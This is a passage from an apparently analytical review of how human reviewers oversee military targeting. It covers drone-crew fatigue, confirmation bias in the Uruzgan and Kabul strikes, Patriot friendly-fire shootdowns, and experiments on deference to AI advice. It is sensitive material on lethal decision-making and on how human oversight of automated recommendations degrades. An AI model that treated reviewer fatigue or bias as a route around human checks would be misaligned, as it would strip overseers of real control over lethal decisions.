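The students agreed with the software's strike recommendations less often as the two hours went on, and agreement fell more steeply for the poorer software. The researchers had expected tired students to rely on the software more, since agreeing with it saves effort. At first students agreed more often than the software's accuracy warranted, but by the end they agreed less often than it warranted. The researchers suggest that judging the software is an extra task on top of judging the tanks, and that tired people drop extra tasks.

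There are other possible explanations for the fall in agreement. Students with the 60 percent software may have learned that it was bad, although that would not explain why agreement also fell with the better software. Fatigue could also cause part of the fall by making students less accurate, even if their attitude to the software stayed the same. For example, a student who ignores the recommendations and is right 90 percent of the time will agree with software that is right 86.7 percent of the time on 79 percent of images, if their errors are unrelated. If fatigue cuts the student's accuracy to 70 percent, agreement falls to 65 percent. With the 60 percent software, the same loss of accuracy lowers agreement only from 58 to 54 percent. This effect would therefore produce a smaller fall with the poorer software, but the actual fall was larger.

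Whatever the cause, these reviewers overrode the machine more as time passed, and their decisions were less accurate for much of the second hour. This doesn't fit the common worry that tired reviewers simply approve what the machine recommends. But in this experiment, disagreeing took one click, the same as agreeing. If a veto needs a written justification and an approval does not, tired reviewers may well approve more instead.

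*The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation* (Lin, 2017) used the same simulator but varied how much other work people had. More work raised their distress and sense of workload. In a related paper, Lin and the Central Florida team found that overloaded operators were less accurate, neglected more images and used the automation less. Overload can apparently lead people to ignore a machine's advice, as can two hours with too little to do.

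The students were untrained, and they worked for a quarter of a crew's eight-hour shift. The software was also much simpler than Maven. It drew boxes around tanks and gave no reasons, and every image had a correct answer that a careful person could find within 20 seconds. Its error rate was high, between one in eight and two in five. Someone checking the output of more accurate software would see mistakes far less often and probably expect them less.

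### Four hours with almost nothing to do

For a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, Hart (2010) gave participants most of the freedoms that sceptics say real crews have. Thirty people worked in threes in a mock command centre, each supervising a separate team of four unmanned vehicles for four hours. The vehicles largely ran themselves. Participants had to identify targets, approve missile launches and review the automation's plans every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group. These tasks required less than 2 percent of their time. The rest of the time, they could talk, eat, read, browse the internet or look at their phones.

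Many participants did more work than the mission required. On average they spent 11.4 percent of the session operating the controls, about six times the required amount, and this barely differed between the groups. Even so, video recordings showed that they gave the screen their full attention only 34 percent of the time, watched it while doing something else for 22 percent, and ignored it for 44 percent. Full attention declined over the first three hours and then levelled off, even though participants were free to chat and snack.

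Its effect on performance is less clear. People who paid more attention tended to find and destroy targets faster, but the correlation narrowly missed statistical significance. The quiet mission produced both higher and lower scores than an earlier experiment in which people were much busier. More than a third of the participants destroyed every hostile target available to them, and five destroyed none.

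The winner was a 19-year-old student with no military experience who did not play video games. She gave the screen her full attention for 75 percent of the four hours, while one of the people beside her slept for nearly half an hour. The runner-up, a 28-year-old man with military experience, spent about two hours in a political argument but looked back at his screen about 42 times an hour during it. The woman he was arguing with turned to a project on her laptop whenever he looked away, and did not make the top eight.

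Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues (2013) conclude from their experiment in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* that people can manage the distraction of boring work by switching their attention efficiently. Four of the five best performers ignored the mission more than a third of the time.

That conclusion depends heavily on the task. The automation kept searching and tracking while people looked away, and the scores measured how quickly people found and destroyed targets, not whether they could tell fighters from civilians. Someone who looked at French's street video 42 times an hour, or about once every 86 seconds, could miss an 11-second suspicious act, and a drone crew waiting for a man to leave a house might easily miss him.

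Mkrtchyan and colleagues tried to teach the runner-up's habit to others. Nine MIT students did two four-hour sessions on the same simulator. In one session, chimes prompted them to look back at the screen, more often at some times than at others. The chimes had no clear benefit, partly because these students hardly needed them, and some found it confusing to hear a prompt when they were already working. The students ignored the mission only 12 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent in Hart's experiment. The researchers point to their low scores on a questionnaire about proneness to boredom as a possible reason. The two small groups did nearly the same job but differed so much that an average from either is a poor guide to any particular crew.

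Choosing the right people might help, but the evidence on whom to choose is inconsistent. Hart found that people who played video games did worse at destroying hostile targets, perhaps because they were used to constant stimulation. Lin found that people with gaming experience performed better and were less distressed. In the Central Florida experiment, standard personality traits did not predict performance.

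### Crews on live missions

In the spring of 2005, Air Force researchers studied 28 pilots, sensor operators and intelligence staff who were working eight-and-a-half-hour shifts on Predator missions over Iraq and Afghanistan from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. *Effects of Shift Work and Sustained Operations* (Thompson, Lopez and colleagues, 2006) describes a 10-minute test in which crew members pressed a button whenever numbers appeared on a small handheld device. Before their shifts, they reacted about as fast as a comparison group of rested pilots. Afterwards, their average reaction time was 10.9 percent longer, and the slowest tenth of their reactions took 17.8 percent longer. Night shifts caused the most slowing.

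These people slowed down even though they could drink coffee and talk to colleagues, and their work had real consequences. The length of time between the two tests made no detectable difference, so the researchers suspect that most of the slowing came early in the shift. But they did not measure how well anyone detected targets during the missions, and pressing a button when a number appears is much easier than noticing a rifle in a courtyard. The tests may also have missed the worst of the decline if relief at the end of a shift improves performance, as it seemed to in Florida.

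Two-thirds of the crew members rated their work as at least moderately boring, including 92 percent of the pilots and 62 percent of the sensor operators. Those who found the work more boring had slower reactions. However, they were already slower before the shift and did not slow down more than the others during it, so boredom does not explain the change in reaction times over the shift.

Their tiredness extended beyond any single shift. On a questionnaire, 54 percent gave answers suggesting a possible sleep disorder caused by shift work, compared with 7 percent of a group who flew on the Air Force's airborne radar planes. The drone crews slept about seven hours a day and, on average, rated their sleep quality as roughly moderate. Limits on flying hours do little for people whose shifts keep moving between day and night. All the pilots and sensor operators were within the Air Force's limits,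 and those who had flown more were no more tired on most measures.

Thompson and colleagues also describe a 1998 study by Barnes and Matz that did measure how well crews spotted targets. It compared Army drone crews on simulated flights of 8 to 10 hours with crews on three-hour flights. At night, the crews on long flights became worse at detecting and recognising targets and slower to react, while those on short flights did not. This suggests that shorter turns at the screen would help, at least at night.

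But breaks mean handovers, which cause problems of their own. In an early experiment on air traffic control, controllers did markedly worse for the first five minutes after taking over. A later study found that nearly half of controllers' errors came in their first 30 minutes on position, though that would be unremarkable if they usually worked for an hour at a time. Several military drone accidents have happened during or straight after a change of crew. Barnes and Matz's crews preferred longer turns because they felt they kept a better grasp of what was happening on the ground. This matters particularly in pattern-of-life work, where someone new may not know which car usually comes on Thursdays.

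The sceptics are probably right that attention in real work does not decline on exactly the same timetable as in the laboratory. The Florida students, who had several jobs to switch between, took 45 minutes or more to go into a sustained slump, and people watching the street video partly recovered on their own. The sceptics' stronger claim, that ordinary working conditions remove the problem, fits the evidence badly. Attention declined at MIT despite the snacks and conversation, and the Predator crews were slower after ordinary shifts, despite whatever variety the job offered. A more promising idea is to let watchers act on what they detect, which removed the decline in one drone simulation.

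### The measurement nobody has published

We found no study from 2025 or 2026 of people monitoring AI-enabled drones, and no study from any year of trained crews vetting a modern AI system's nominations across a full shift. Image analysts have been studied even less than pilots, since the Predator study included only three intelligence staff.

Trained crews might do better or worse than the people in these experiments. Training might help, since six of Hart's eight best performers had military experience, compared with 43 percent of all participants. But real shifts are two to four times as long as the simulated sessions, and the Predator crews were already chronically tired when their shifts began.

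Researchers in other fields have begun to propose suitable measurements. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), on people overseeing software that carries out tasks for them, suggests checking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and whether people disagree with the software less over time. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) makes a similar case for cyber defence, where the software people use can already record signs that they are overloaded.

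A targeting system could presumably log how long each nomination stays open and what the reviewer decides. Researchers could use those logs to check whether reviews get shorter towards the end of a shift. They would also need to know which nominations were mistakes to tell whether reviews get worse, and that can be very hard to establish after a real strike.

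## How expectation shapes what watchers think they see

In most of the failures in the experiments on long watches, people didn't notice something. People can also pay close attention and misread what they see. One cause is confirmation bias, which Khan (2023) defines in *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* as a tendency to look for, analyse or remember information in a way that supports an existing belief.

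When a crew expects an attack, confirmation bias mainly produces false alarms, whereas the vigilance decrement mainly produces misses. People are reluctant to report a target when targets are rare, but a warning that fighters are on their way tonight makes them more willing to.

An expectation can reasonably guide where a watcher looks. Someone who knows that a militia moves its rockets in water trucks should look harder at water trucks. The mistake is to interpret an ambiguous act in light of the suspicion and then count that act as further evidence for it.

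### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

Before dawn, a US Special Forces team landed with 50 Afghan police and soldiers near Khod, a village in Uruzgan province in southern Afghanistan, to look for a bomb factory. *Under Afghan Skies (2)*, a post on the geographer Derek Gregory's blog Geographical Imaginations, uses the official inquiry's files to reconstruct how some vehicles came under suspicion. The soldiers were intercepting Taliban radio calls for fighters to gather when one of them saw headlights flashing to the north. The crew of an AC-130 gunship found the vehicles five or six kilometres away, but could make out only warm shapes in the back. The airman who coordinated aircraft for the ground commander immediately replied that the vehicles were "bad". Nine minutes later he cited "tactical maneuvering" as grounds for an air strike.

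The gunship's commander was reluctant to fire even in front of the vehicles without knowing who was in them, and asked for a Predator drone to observe them. The Predator's pilot picked up the word "tactical" and used it repeatedly. He later told investigators it meant the people weren't moving as randomly as he would expect normal civilians to move.

The Predator's crew in Nevada followed the vehicles for more than three and a half hours. Image analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same video, as did staff at a Special Forces headquarters in Kandahar. The screeners could send text messages to the crew and to Kandahar but could not contact the ground team directly, so the team relied on the Predator pilot to relay the screeners' findings by radio.

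Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* recounts how the crew questioned the screeners' reports of children. At 5:36 the screeners reported at least one child near a vehicle, and two minutes later they reported two. The sensor operator swore and said he didn't think children would be out at that hour. The pilot complained that the screeners were quicker to report children than rifles, and told the ground team about two "possible" children. About two hours later, after a discussion of whether these were toddlers or teenagers, the screeners themselves revised the count to one adolescent. The coordinator on the ground answered that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

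By then the vehicles had turned west, and the ground team wondered whether they were trying to get round its flank. The lead screener wrote to the crew that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area, and then that they were too far away to be flanking anyone. The crew's intelligence coordinator first replied that it was too soon to tell, and then that passing jets had spooked the drivers. Nobody passed the screener's view on to the ground team.

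Colonel Gus Benton, a senior commander at Bagram, was watching too. At 8:20 he telephoned Kandahar to press for a strike because he believed the vehicles were closing in on the team. According to one of the investigators, the vehicles had moved away from Khod, from about 5½ kilometres when the gunship found them to about 15 when the helicopters hit them. The investigator pointed out to Benton that an icon on the video showed their direction, and Benton said he had missed it.

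A military lawyer in Kandahar, who had started watching shortly after eight, saw no hostile act or intent and advised against an air strike. The staff there agreed to have helicopters stop the vehicles so that soldiers could search them. The ground commander never heard about this plan. He had received new reports that fighters were surrounding him, and he cleared two other helicopters to attack.

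They fired at about 8:46. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*, their crews stopped after the first salvo because they saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested that women were present. Everyone in the vehicles was a civilian. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured, while Holder's *The centrality of militarised drone operators in militarised drone operations* gives the military's figure as up to 16 dead. Holder adds that the passengers had no weapons, although the drone crew and the screeners had both reported rifles.

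The official inquiries reached different conclusions about the crew. Major General Timothy McHale found that the crew had ignored or downplayed signs that the convoy was harmless. Brigadier General Robert Otto, who led a second inquiry, thought McHale had overstated the crew's role. Holder warns that it is easy to mistake the crew's part for the whole story when reading the transcript of their conversation, which Cloud, Moore and Welsh (2011) made public in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*. The transcript records everything the crew said and heard, but very little of what anyone else did. The crew's language was often vile, but the ground commander also had the radio intercepts as evidence, and his own headquarters failed to tell him about its doubts.

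Some of that failure was inattention. The junior officer on the night shift in Kandahar did what McHale called "a pretty passive kind of watching" while all three of his available superiors slept. But the people who studied the video most closely were also the most confident in their misreading of it.

No automated nomination is known to have played any part. Soldiers saw some headlights, and people did the rest.

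### Kabul, 29 August 2021

Three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 US service members and more than 100 civilians at Kabul airport, US forces were expecting another attack. General Kenneth McKenzie gave the official timeline in a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). More than 60 intelligence reports had arrived in 36 hours, some of them conflicting, and they repeatedly mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. Up to six Reaper drones were watching a compound that analysts linked to the local branch of Islamic State, and at 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla stopped there.

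A strike cell followed the car for eight hours. *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* (Mahshie, 2021) places the cell in Qatar. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. He was picking up his employer's laptop, driving colleagues to and from work and taking water home to his family. By coincidence, at about the time the strike cell saw men unloading bags and jugs from his car, it received a report that an Islamic State cell leader was dropping off supplies.

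At 4:53 in the afternoon a missile hit the parked car and killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

Khan, who used 66 partly redacted pages of the command's investigation, reports nobody in the cell arguing before the strike that the driver might be innocent. There were at least two reasons to pause. One witness told investigators that new intelligence indicated the airport attack had been delayed until the next day, but the team was worried about losing the car. A CIA drone also picked up children, possibly inside the car, moments before impact, though the released pages don't mention this. According to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*, the Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, later found that a child had been visible two minutes before the strike.

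Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reports that Said blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". In Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), he describes a breakdown of the whole process and says no individual was criminally negligent.

The expectation had some basis. Rockets did hit the airport the next day, and Khan reports that they came from a white Toyota about 200 metres from the compound. But Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* points out that Corollas are the most common vehicles in Afghanistan, so the intelligence that led the cell to look for a white Corolla was nearly useless for telling whether this was the right one.

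McKenzie said people selected the car because it stopped at a place they were already watching. No public account describes software proposing the car, but Said's full report is classified.

### How ordinary acts became evidence

The table lists some of the ambiguous acts in both cases with the labels the watchers gave them, as Geographical Imaginations and Khan report them. The explanation of the packages comes from the NZ Herald's account of the military's later findings.

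| What the watchers saw | How they labelled it | The likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Uruzgan: passengers stop at dawn to pray | What the Taliban do before fighting | Dawn prayer |
| Uruzgan: passengers get out without rifles | They left their weapons in the vehicles | They had no weapons |
| Uruzgan: two men seem to struggle by a truck | Possible use of human shields | Unclear |
| Uruzgan: the vehicles turn away from the soldiers | Flanking | Travellers heading for the main road |
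| Kabul: men load packages carefully | Explosives | Probably water containers |
| Kabul: the car takes an erratic route | Avoiding cameras before an attack | Errands and lifts for colleagues |
| Kabul: someone shuts a gate behind the car | An accomplice at a staging site | An ordinary arrival at a walled house |

In the second row, the crew counted the absence of evidence against the passengers. Once a crew reasons like that, it is hard to say what the passengers could have done to look innocent. Investigators asked the coordinator on the ground almost the same question, and he answered that the passengers could have travelled north.

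The labels also hid the observations behind them. "Tactical" and "flanking" contain conclusions, and someone who hears them over a radio can't easily work out that all the truck did was turn west. Even the lead screener, who was rightly sceptical about the flanking, showed the bias when she found the dawn prayer very suspicious, because she had learned in training that fighters pray before an attack.

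### Whether longer watching helps

Watching for longer may also produce evidence of innocence. McKenzie relied on this idea when he said that future strikes in Afghanistan would allow more time to study patterns of life. He said the Kabul strike was "not a rushed strike", but also that the team had lacked the time for such study. According to Just Security, Said also thought the compressed timeline made careful analysis difficult.

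More time helps only if the watchers interpret each new act fairly. How much an act should change their suspicion depends on how much more or less likely the act is if the suspicion is true than if it is false. Suppose a team thinks a car has a 10 percent chance of carrying a bomb, and then sees eight separate acts, such as someone putting jugs in the boot. If bombers and other drivers do these things equally often, the probability should stay at 10 percent. If the team wrongly treats each act as 1.5 times as likely from a bomber, the odds grow about 26-fold and the probability reaches 74 percent. But if each act is actually 0.8 times as likely from a bomber, a team that interprets them correctly will end up below 2 percent. A longer watch would make the first team's estimate less accurate and the second team's more accurate.

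Uruzgan partly supports the optimists. If the gunship commander had not asked for a better look, the first shots might have come more than three hours earlier. The longer watch revealed children and a convoy moving away, which led the staff in Kandahar to prefer a search to an air strike. The Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* reports that senior officers credit drones with vastly improving their ability to tell friend from foe, but adds that the video can prompt commanders to decide before they understand what they are seeing.

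The notorious cases are also a biased sample. When a crew sees a child and calls off a strike, nobody dies and there is probably no public inquiry, so we can't use the Uruzgan and Kabul strikes to estimate how often long surveillance saves people.

Coming to the evidence fresh may help more than watching for longer. The lawyer in Kandahar had not watched through the night, when the crew built up its story. But the screeners had watched for hours and were still sceptical, so their distance from the crew may have helped instead. Said reviewed the Kabul evidence over weeks and saw what the cell had missed, but he already knew the outcome.

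### When the machine was right

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own mistaken judgment. The researchers cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, the rejection of machine advice that is at least as good as one's own judgment.

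The system's data showed the airliner climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending. That sounds more like misreading a display than refusing to believe it. Evidence that the equipment is accurate might help a crew that distrusts it, but people who expect an attack can trust a display completely and still misread it.

### A machine's label as the first hypothesis

Software could also supply the mistaken expectation. If it marks a car as a possible bomb carrier, everyone who then opens the video starts roughly where the Kabul cell was at 8:52, already suspecting the car, and may interpret the next eight hours of footage to fit that suspicion.

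This is an inference from the human cases. In an opinion piece, *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues that a system can remove alternatives before a commander sees them by choosing what to show, and that confidence scores anchor people's judgments. The experiment by Kahn and colleagues doesn't settle the question, because participants identified the target before they saw the advice. To test the idea, researchers could show two groups the same long footage, give only one group a label at the start, and compare how the groups described what happened.

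A machine's label might mislead people more than a colleague's hunch, because it can look like independent confirmation. If the software marks a car because it stopped at a suspect compound, and the analysts suspect it for the same reason, the team may count one fact twice. The Predator pilot in Uruzgan did something similar with human screeners, telling his crew that he would make a radio call, look over at the screeners' messages and find that they had written the same thing.

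Software might also make it harder for a crew to talk themselves out of a doubt. A detector that marked a child in frame after frame would keep doing so no matter how irritated the crew became, though someone would still have to tell the ground commander.

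## When people follow or reject machine advice

A detector that keeps marking a child will help only if the crew believes it. Most writing about AI and targeting addresses the opposite problem, in which people believe software that is wrong. Experiments on military tasks have found both problems. In some, people gave up correct judgments because a robot disagreed at random. In another, labels had no detectable effect on cadets, even when the labels were correct.

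### Several mistakes about one truck

Suppose software marks a truck in a courtyard as carrying rockets, but anyone who studies the video can see that it is carrying irrigation pipes.

A reviewer shows the vigilance decrement when she misses the pipes three hours into her shift because her attention has lapsed, though she would have noticed them at the start. The software is not the cause, since she would probably have missed them even if a colleague had pointed out the truck instead.

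Complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. A reviewer who never opens the video because the software has been right all week is complacent, even if he is alert and working hard on something else.

Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants. A reviewer makes what psychologists call an error of commission if he sees something in the video that looks a lot like pipes but approves the strike because he assumes the software is right. He makes an error of omission if the software fails to mark a family asleep beside the truck and he doesn't look for people because he sees no boxes around any.

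Kahn and colleagues saw algorithm aversion in the crew of the Vincennes. The story would illustrate it if the software correctly labeled the load as pipes, but a reviewer distrusted the software and went with her own hunch that they were rockets.

A break might cure the lapse of attention, but it would do little for the man who sees no reason to open the video.

The word "warrants" matters in these definitions. Suppose the software is right 95 percent of the time, a reviewer working alone is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Over 100 trucks they will disagree about 23, and the software will be right about 19 of those. If the reviewer has nothing else to go on, she should defer to the software whenever they disagree, and she will then approve every mistake it makes. So a wrong approval doesn't prove automation bias. To show bias, a researcher has to know how accurate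 the advice was, how accurate the person was without it, and what the person could have known about either.

### Why steady accuracy causes trouble

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias in 1996 as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing", a phrase that Kahn and colleagues quote, meaning that people accept the machine's answer instead of looking for evidence. In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse on a monitoring task than people without one. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its advice when other instruments contradicted it.

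Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in 2010 that complacency and automation bias overlap, because both depend on where people direct their attention. Complacency appears mainly when people are doing several tasks at once. They shift their attention from the tasks the machine seems to be handling well to the others, which is often sensible until the machine fails.

A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a system whose accuracy stayed steady than with one whose accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues take this to mean that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. But the comparison they cite is between steady and varying accuracy, so it may show only that people keep checking a system they have seen fail. Either way, this is a problem for targeting, because developers who improve the software also remove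 the failures that keep reviewers suspicious.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator consents, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles from the 1970s. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of mistakes because they were planning for nuclear war, but Patriot crews operate where many friendly aircraft are flying.

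Hawley is an Army psychologist who had worked with the Patriot on and off since the late 1970s. By his account, the Army was so pleased with the automatic mode's performance against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 that it became complacent and reduced its crews' training and experience. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about the likely consequences. In 2004 an Army investigator told him that he had predicted everything that went wrong.

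On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the battery to fire in self-defence. According to FlightGlobal's (2004) report on the British inquiry, the equipment meant to identify the Tornado as friendly had probably lost power, although it seemed normal to the aircrew.

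The operators followed a wrong classification, which looks like an error of commission, but the Army was at least as responsible as the crew for the excessive trust in the software. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory body, found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software and that a battery in the field could be almost cut off from other sources of information. According to an Army briefing quoted in GovExec's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, so some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had weakened.

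Commanders responded by putting the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before any shot. Then radar interference produced a false missile track, and a tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18 instead. According to the Defense Science Board, the two shootdowns killed three aircrew in all.

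Automation bias explains the second shootdown poorly, because the director wasn't trying to follow a recommendation. He either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or had forgotten, and the order he gave as part of the human check released the weapon. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had failed to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thought that was unfair and attributed the board's view partly to hindsight.

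The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the Patriot's friendly-fire rate at 18 percent of engagements, or two of 11. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft on roughly one sortie in 20,000. The system almost always left friendly aircraft alone, but nearly a fifth of its shots were mistakes because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. An operator who knows only that the system is nearly always right will trust a missile warning far too much. She also needs to know how often those warnings are right.

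Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, saw the problem as one of vigilance and asked how to keep crews alert through 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom before one minute of panic. Hawley agrees that people are bad at such monitoring. But his account contains no evidence that the crews were inattentive, and an alert crew with the same training might well have fired at the Tornado too. The Army has since taught crews to question the system's classifications, but when Hawley wrote in 2017, it had not made their training much longer.

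### Random advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest experimental support for the fear that people will defer to a machine. In the experiment, 135 California students played drone operators. In each of 12 trials, a student saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each. Four were marked with a tick for enemies and four with a tilde for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to say which symbol it had carried. After a humanlike robot gave its opinion, the student answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

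The researchers first showed the students pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, so they would take the task seriously. The robot told them it could make mistakes. It didn't actually analyse the images, and it disagreed with the students in half the trials regardless of whether they were right.

When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time, and they went against their original identification in 61.9 percent of their decisions about whether to kill. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 percent in their first answers to 53.8 percent after the robot disagreed. In an online version with 423 American adults, people reversed 67.3 percent of identifications, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent. The robot's appearance made little difference. A plain machine that displayed its verdicts in a text box changed people's minds 65.1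 percent of the time, compared with 67.9 percent for the humanoid.

Nobody told the participants how often they or the robot were right, and they had no way to find out. The online group rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Given those beliefs, changing their answers was reasonable. The bias was in the beliefs, because people credited the robot with a competence they had seen no evidence of.

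Students who reversed their answer after the machine disagreed had been less confident at the start (49 percent on average) than those who kept theirs (66 percent). People were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so they resisted advice to kill more than advice to spare.

The experiment was largely a memory test. The symbol had disappeared by the time the robot gave its opinion, so the students could not check it. Someone reviewing a target nomination can usually look at the picture again. Holbrook and colleagues themselves say the task does not resemble real military target identification.

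### The public and the cadets

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised five times with feedback. They then judged ten more aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds they received advice described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

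People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Random advice would contradict them about half the time, so if they rarely switched when the adviser agreed, they switched roughly 46 percent of the time when it disagreed. That is somewhat less than in Holbrook's experiments, but still a lot. They switched more often in the harder rounds, and less often if they had done well during practice.

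The description of the adviser also mattered. People switched more for a human than for an AI when the adviser was described as having gone through "extensive testing and training", but more for the AI when the adviser was described as still in training. So the same public can look averse to algorithms or biased towards them, depending on how the researcher describes the adviser.

Horowitz and Kahn were most interested in people's background in AI, which they measured with questions about knowledge, familiarity and use. With other factors held constant, people with the least background switched 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with somewhat more and 16 percent for those with the most. They interpret this as slight aversion among people who know nothing about AI, automation bias among those who know a little, and better judgment among those who know a lot.

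The measure doesn't fully support that interpretation. A switch counts the same whether it corrects a mistake or creates one, so a higher switching rate doesn't necessarily mean more bias. The upper end of the curve also depends on few people. Three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and only 25 people answered both knowledge questions perfectly.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. They focused on the easier rounds with AI advice, where a careful person could check the advice against the visible features. The cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 percent), compared with 143 of 1,592 (9.0 percent) for the survey group.

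The paper also gives higher rates of 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. The lower rates use all the rounds just described, including those where the advice was right and nobody could make this mistake. The higher rates are estimates from a statistical model that used only the 870 rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes to it. About half the advice was wrong, so leaving out the other half roughly doubles the rate. The higher figures are the better guide to what happens when a reviewer gets a bad recommendation.

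The published rates probably understate how often people gave up a correct answer when the AI contradicted it, because the wrong advice sometimes matched a first answer that was already wrong. During practice, the cadets got 77 percent right and the public 52 percent. If their first answers in the test were as accurate as in practice, the cadets gave up about 11 percent of the correct answers that the AI contradicted, and the public about 35 percent. On that assumption, the cadets' advantage was larger than the published rates suggest.

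Kahn and colleagues' figures for algorithm aversion are less convincing. They report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, far more often than the groups followed wrong advice. But the researchers count someone as following advice only if the person switched to it. The design should have produced about 524 easy rounds with AI advice for the cadets, and the analysis has 516, so the researchers probably removed few, if any, rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. If they left those rounds in, a cadet who answered correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as averse to algorithms.

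The totals support the same conclusion. The AI was right in roughly 258 of the cadets' rounds, and the analysis records 229 rejections. If all of those were rejections of correct advice, the cadets rejected nearly nine-tenths of it, which is unlikely given that they could identify most aircraft unaided. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in a first answer.

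The cadets' resistance to wrong advice seems better supported, though its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training, which includes AI, may explain it. But the public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets and before chatbots were common. In the model, background in AI also didn't predict errors, so this sample doesn't directly support the idea that knowledge of AI protected the cadets.

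The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the matched public's switching rate hardly changed with the description. Paying attention to testing is a good habit, but it didn't help in this experiment because the "tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other.

### Officers who preferred human intelligence

Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross used a setting much closer to real targeting. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), they built a detailed replica of an AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the basic comparison, in which participants assess intelligence about a target that comes from either an AI or human analysts.

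Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and giving participants more detailed information removed it. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, these "explainable AI" features, which show what a recommendation is based on, also led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

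The researchers found no automation bias, which seriously challenges the assumption that officers will automatically defer to a machine. But the study compared machine intelligence with intelligence from human analysts, so the result would look the same if officers trusted both too much and the analysts slightly more. And if the machine is less reliable than the analysts, officers' reluctance to kill bystanders based on its advice is sensible rather than a case of algorithm aversion.

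The effect of the explanations is just as hard to judge. They made people as willing to approve a strike based on the machine's intelligence as one based on a human's. That is an improvement if the details helped people tell good recommendations from bad ones, but a danger if the details only reassured people. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely. Shereshevsky himself warns that this is a single study with clear limitations, and its findings seem to conflict with press reports of officers approving targets in Gaza within seconds.

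### Labels that made no detectable difference

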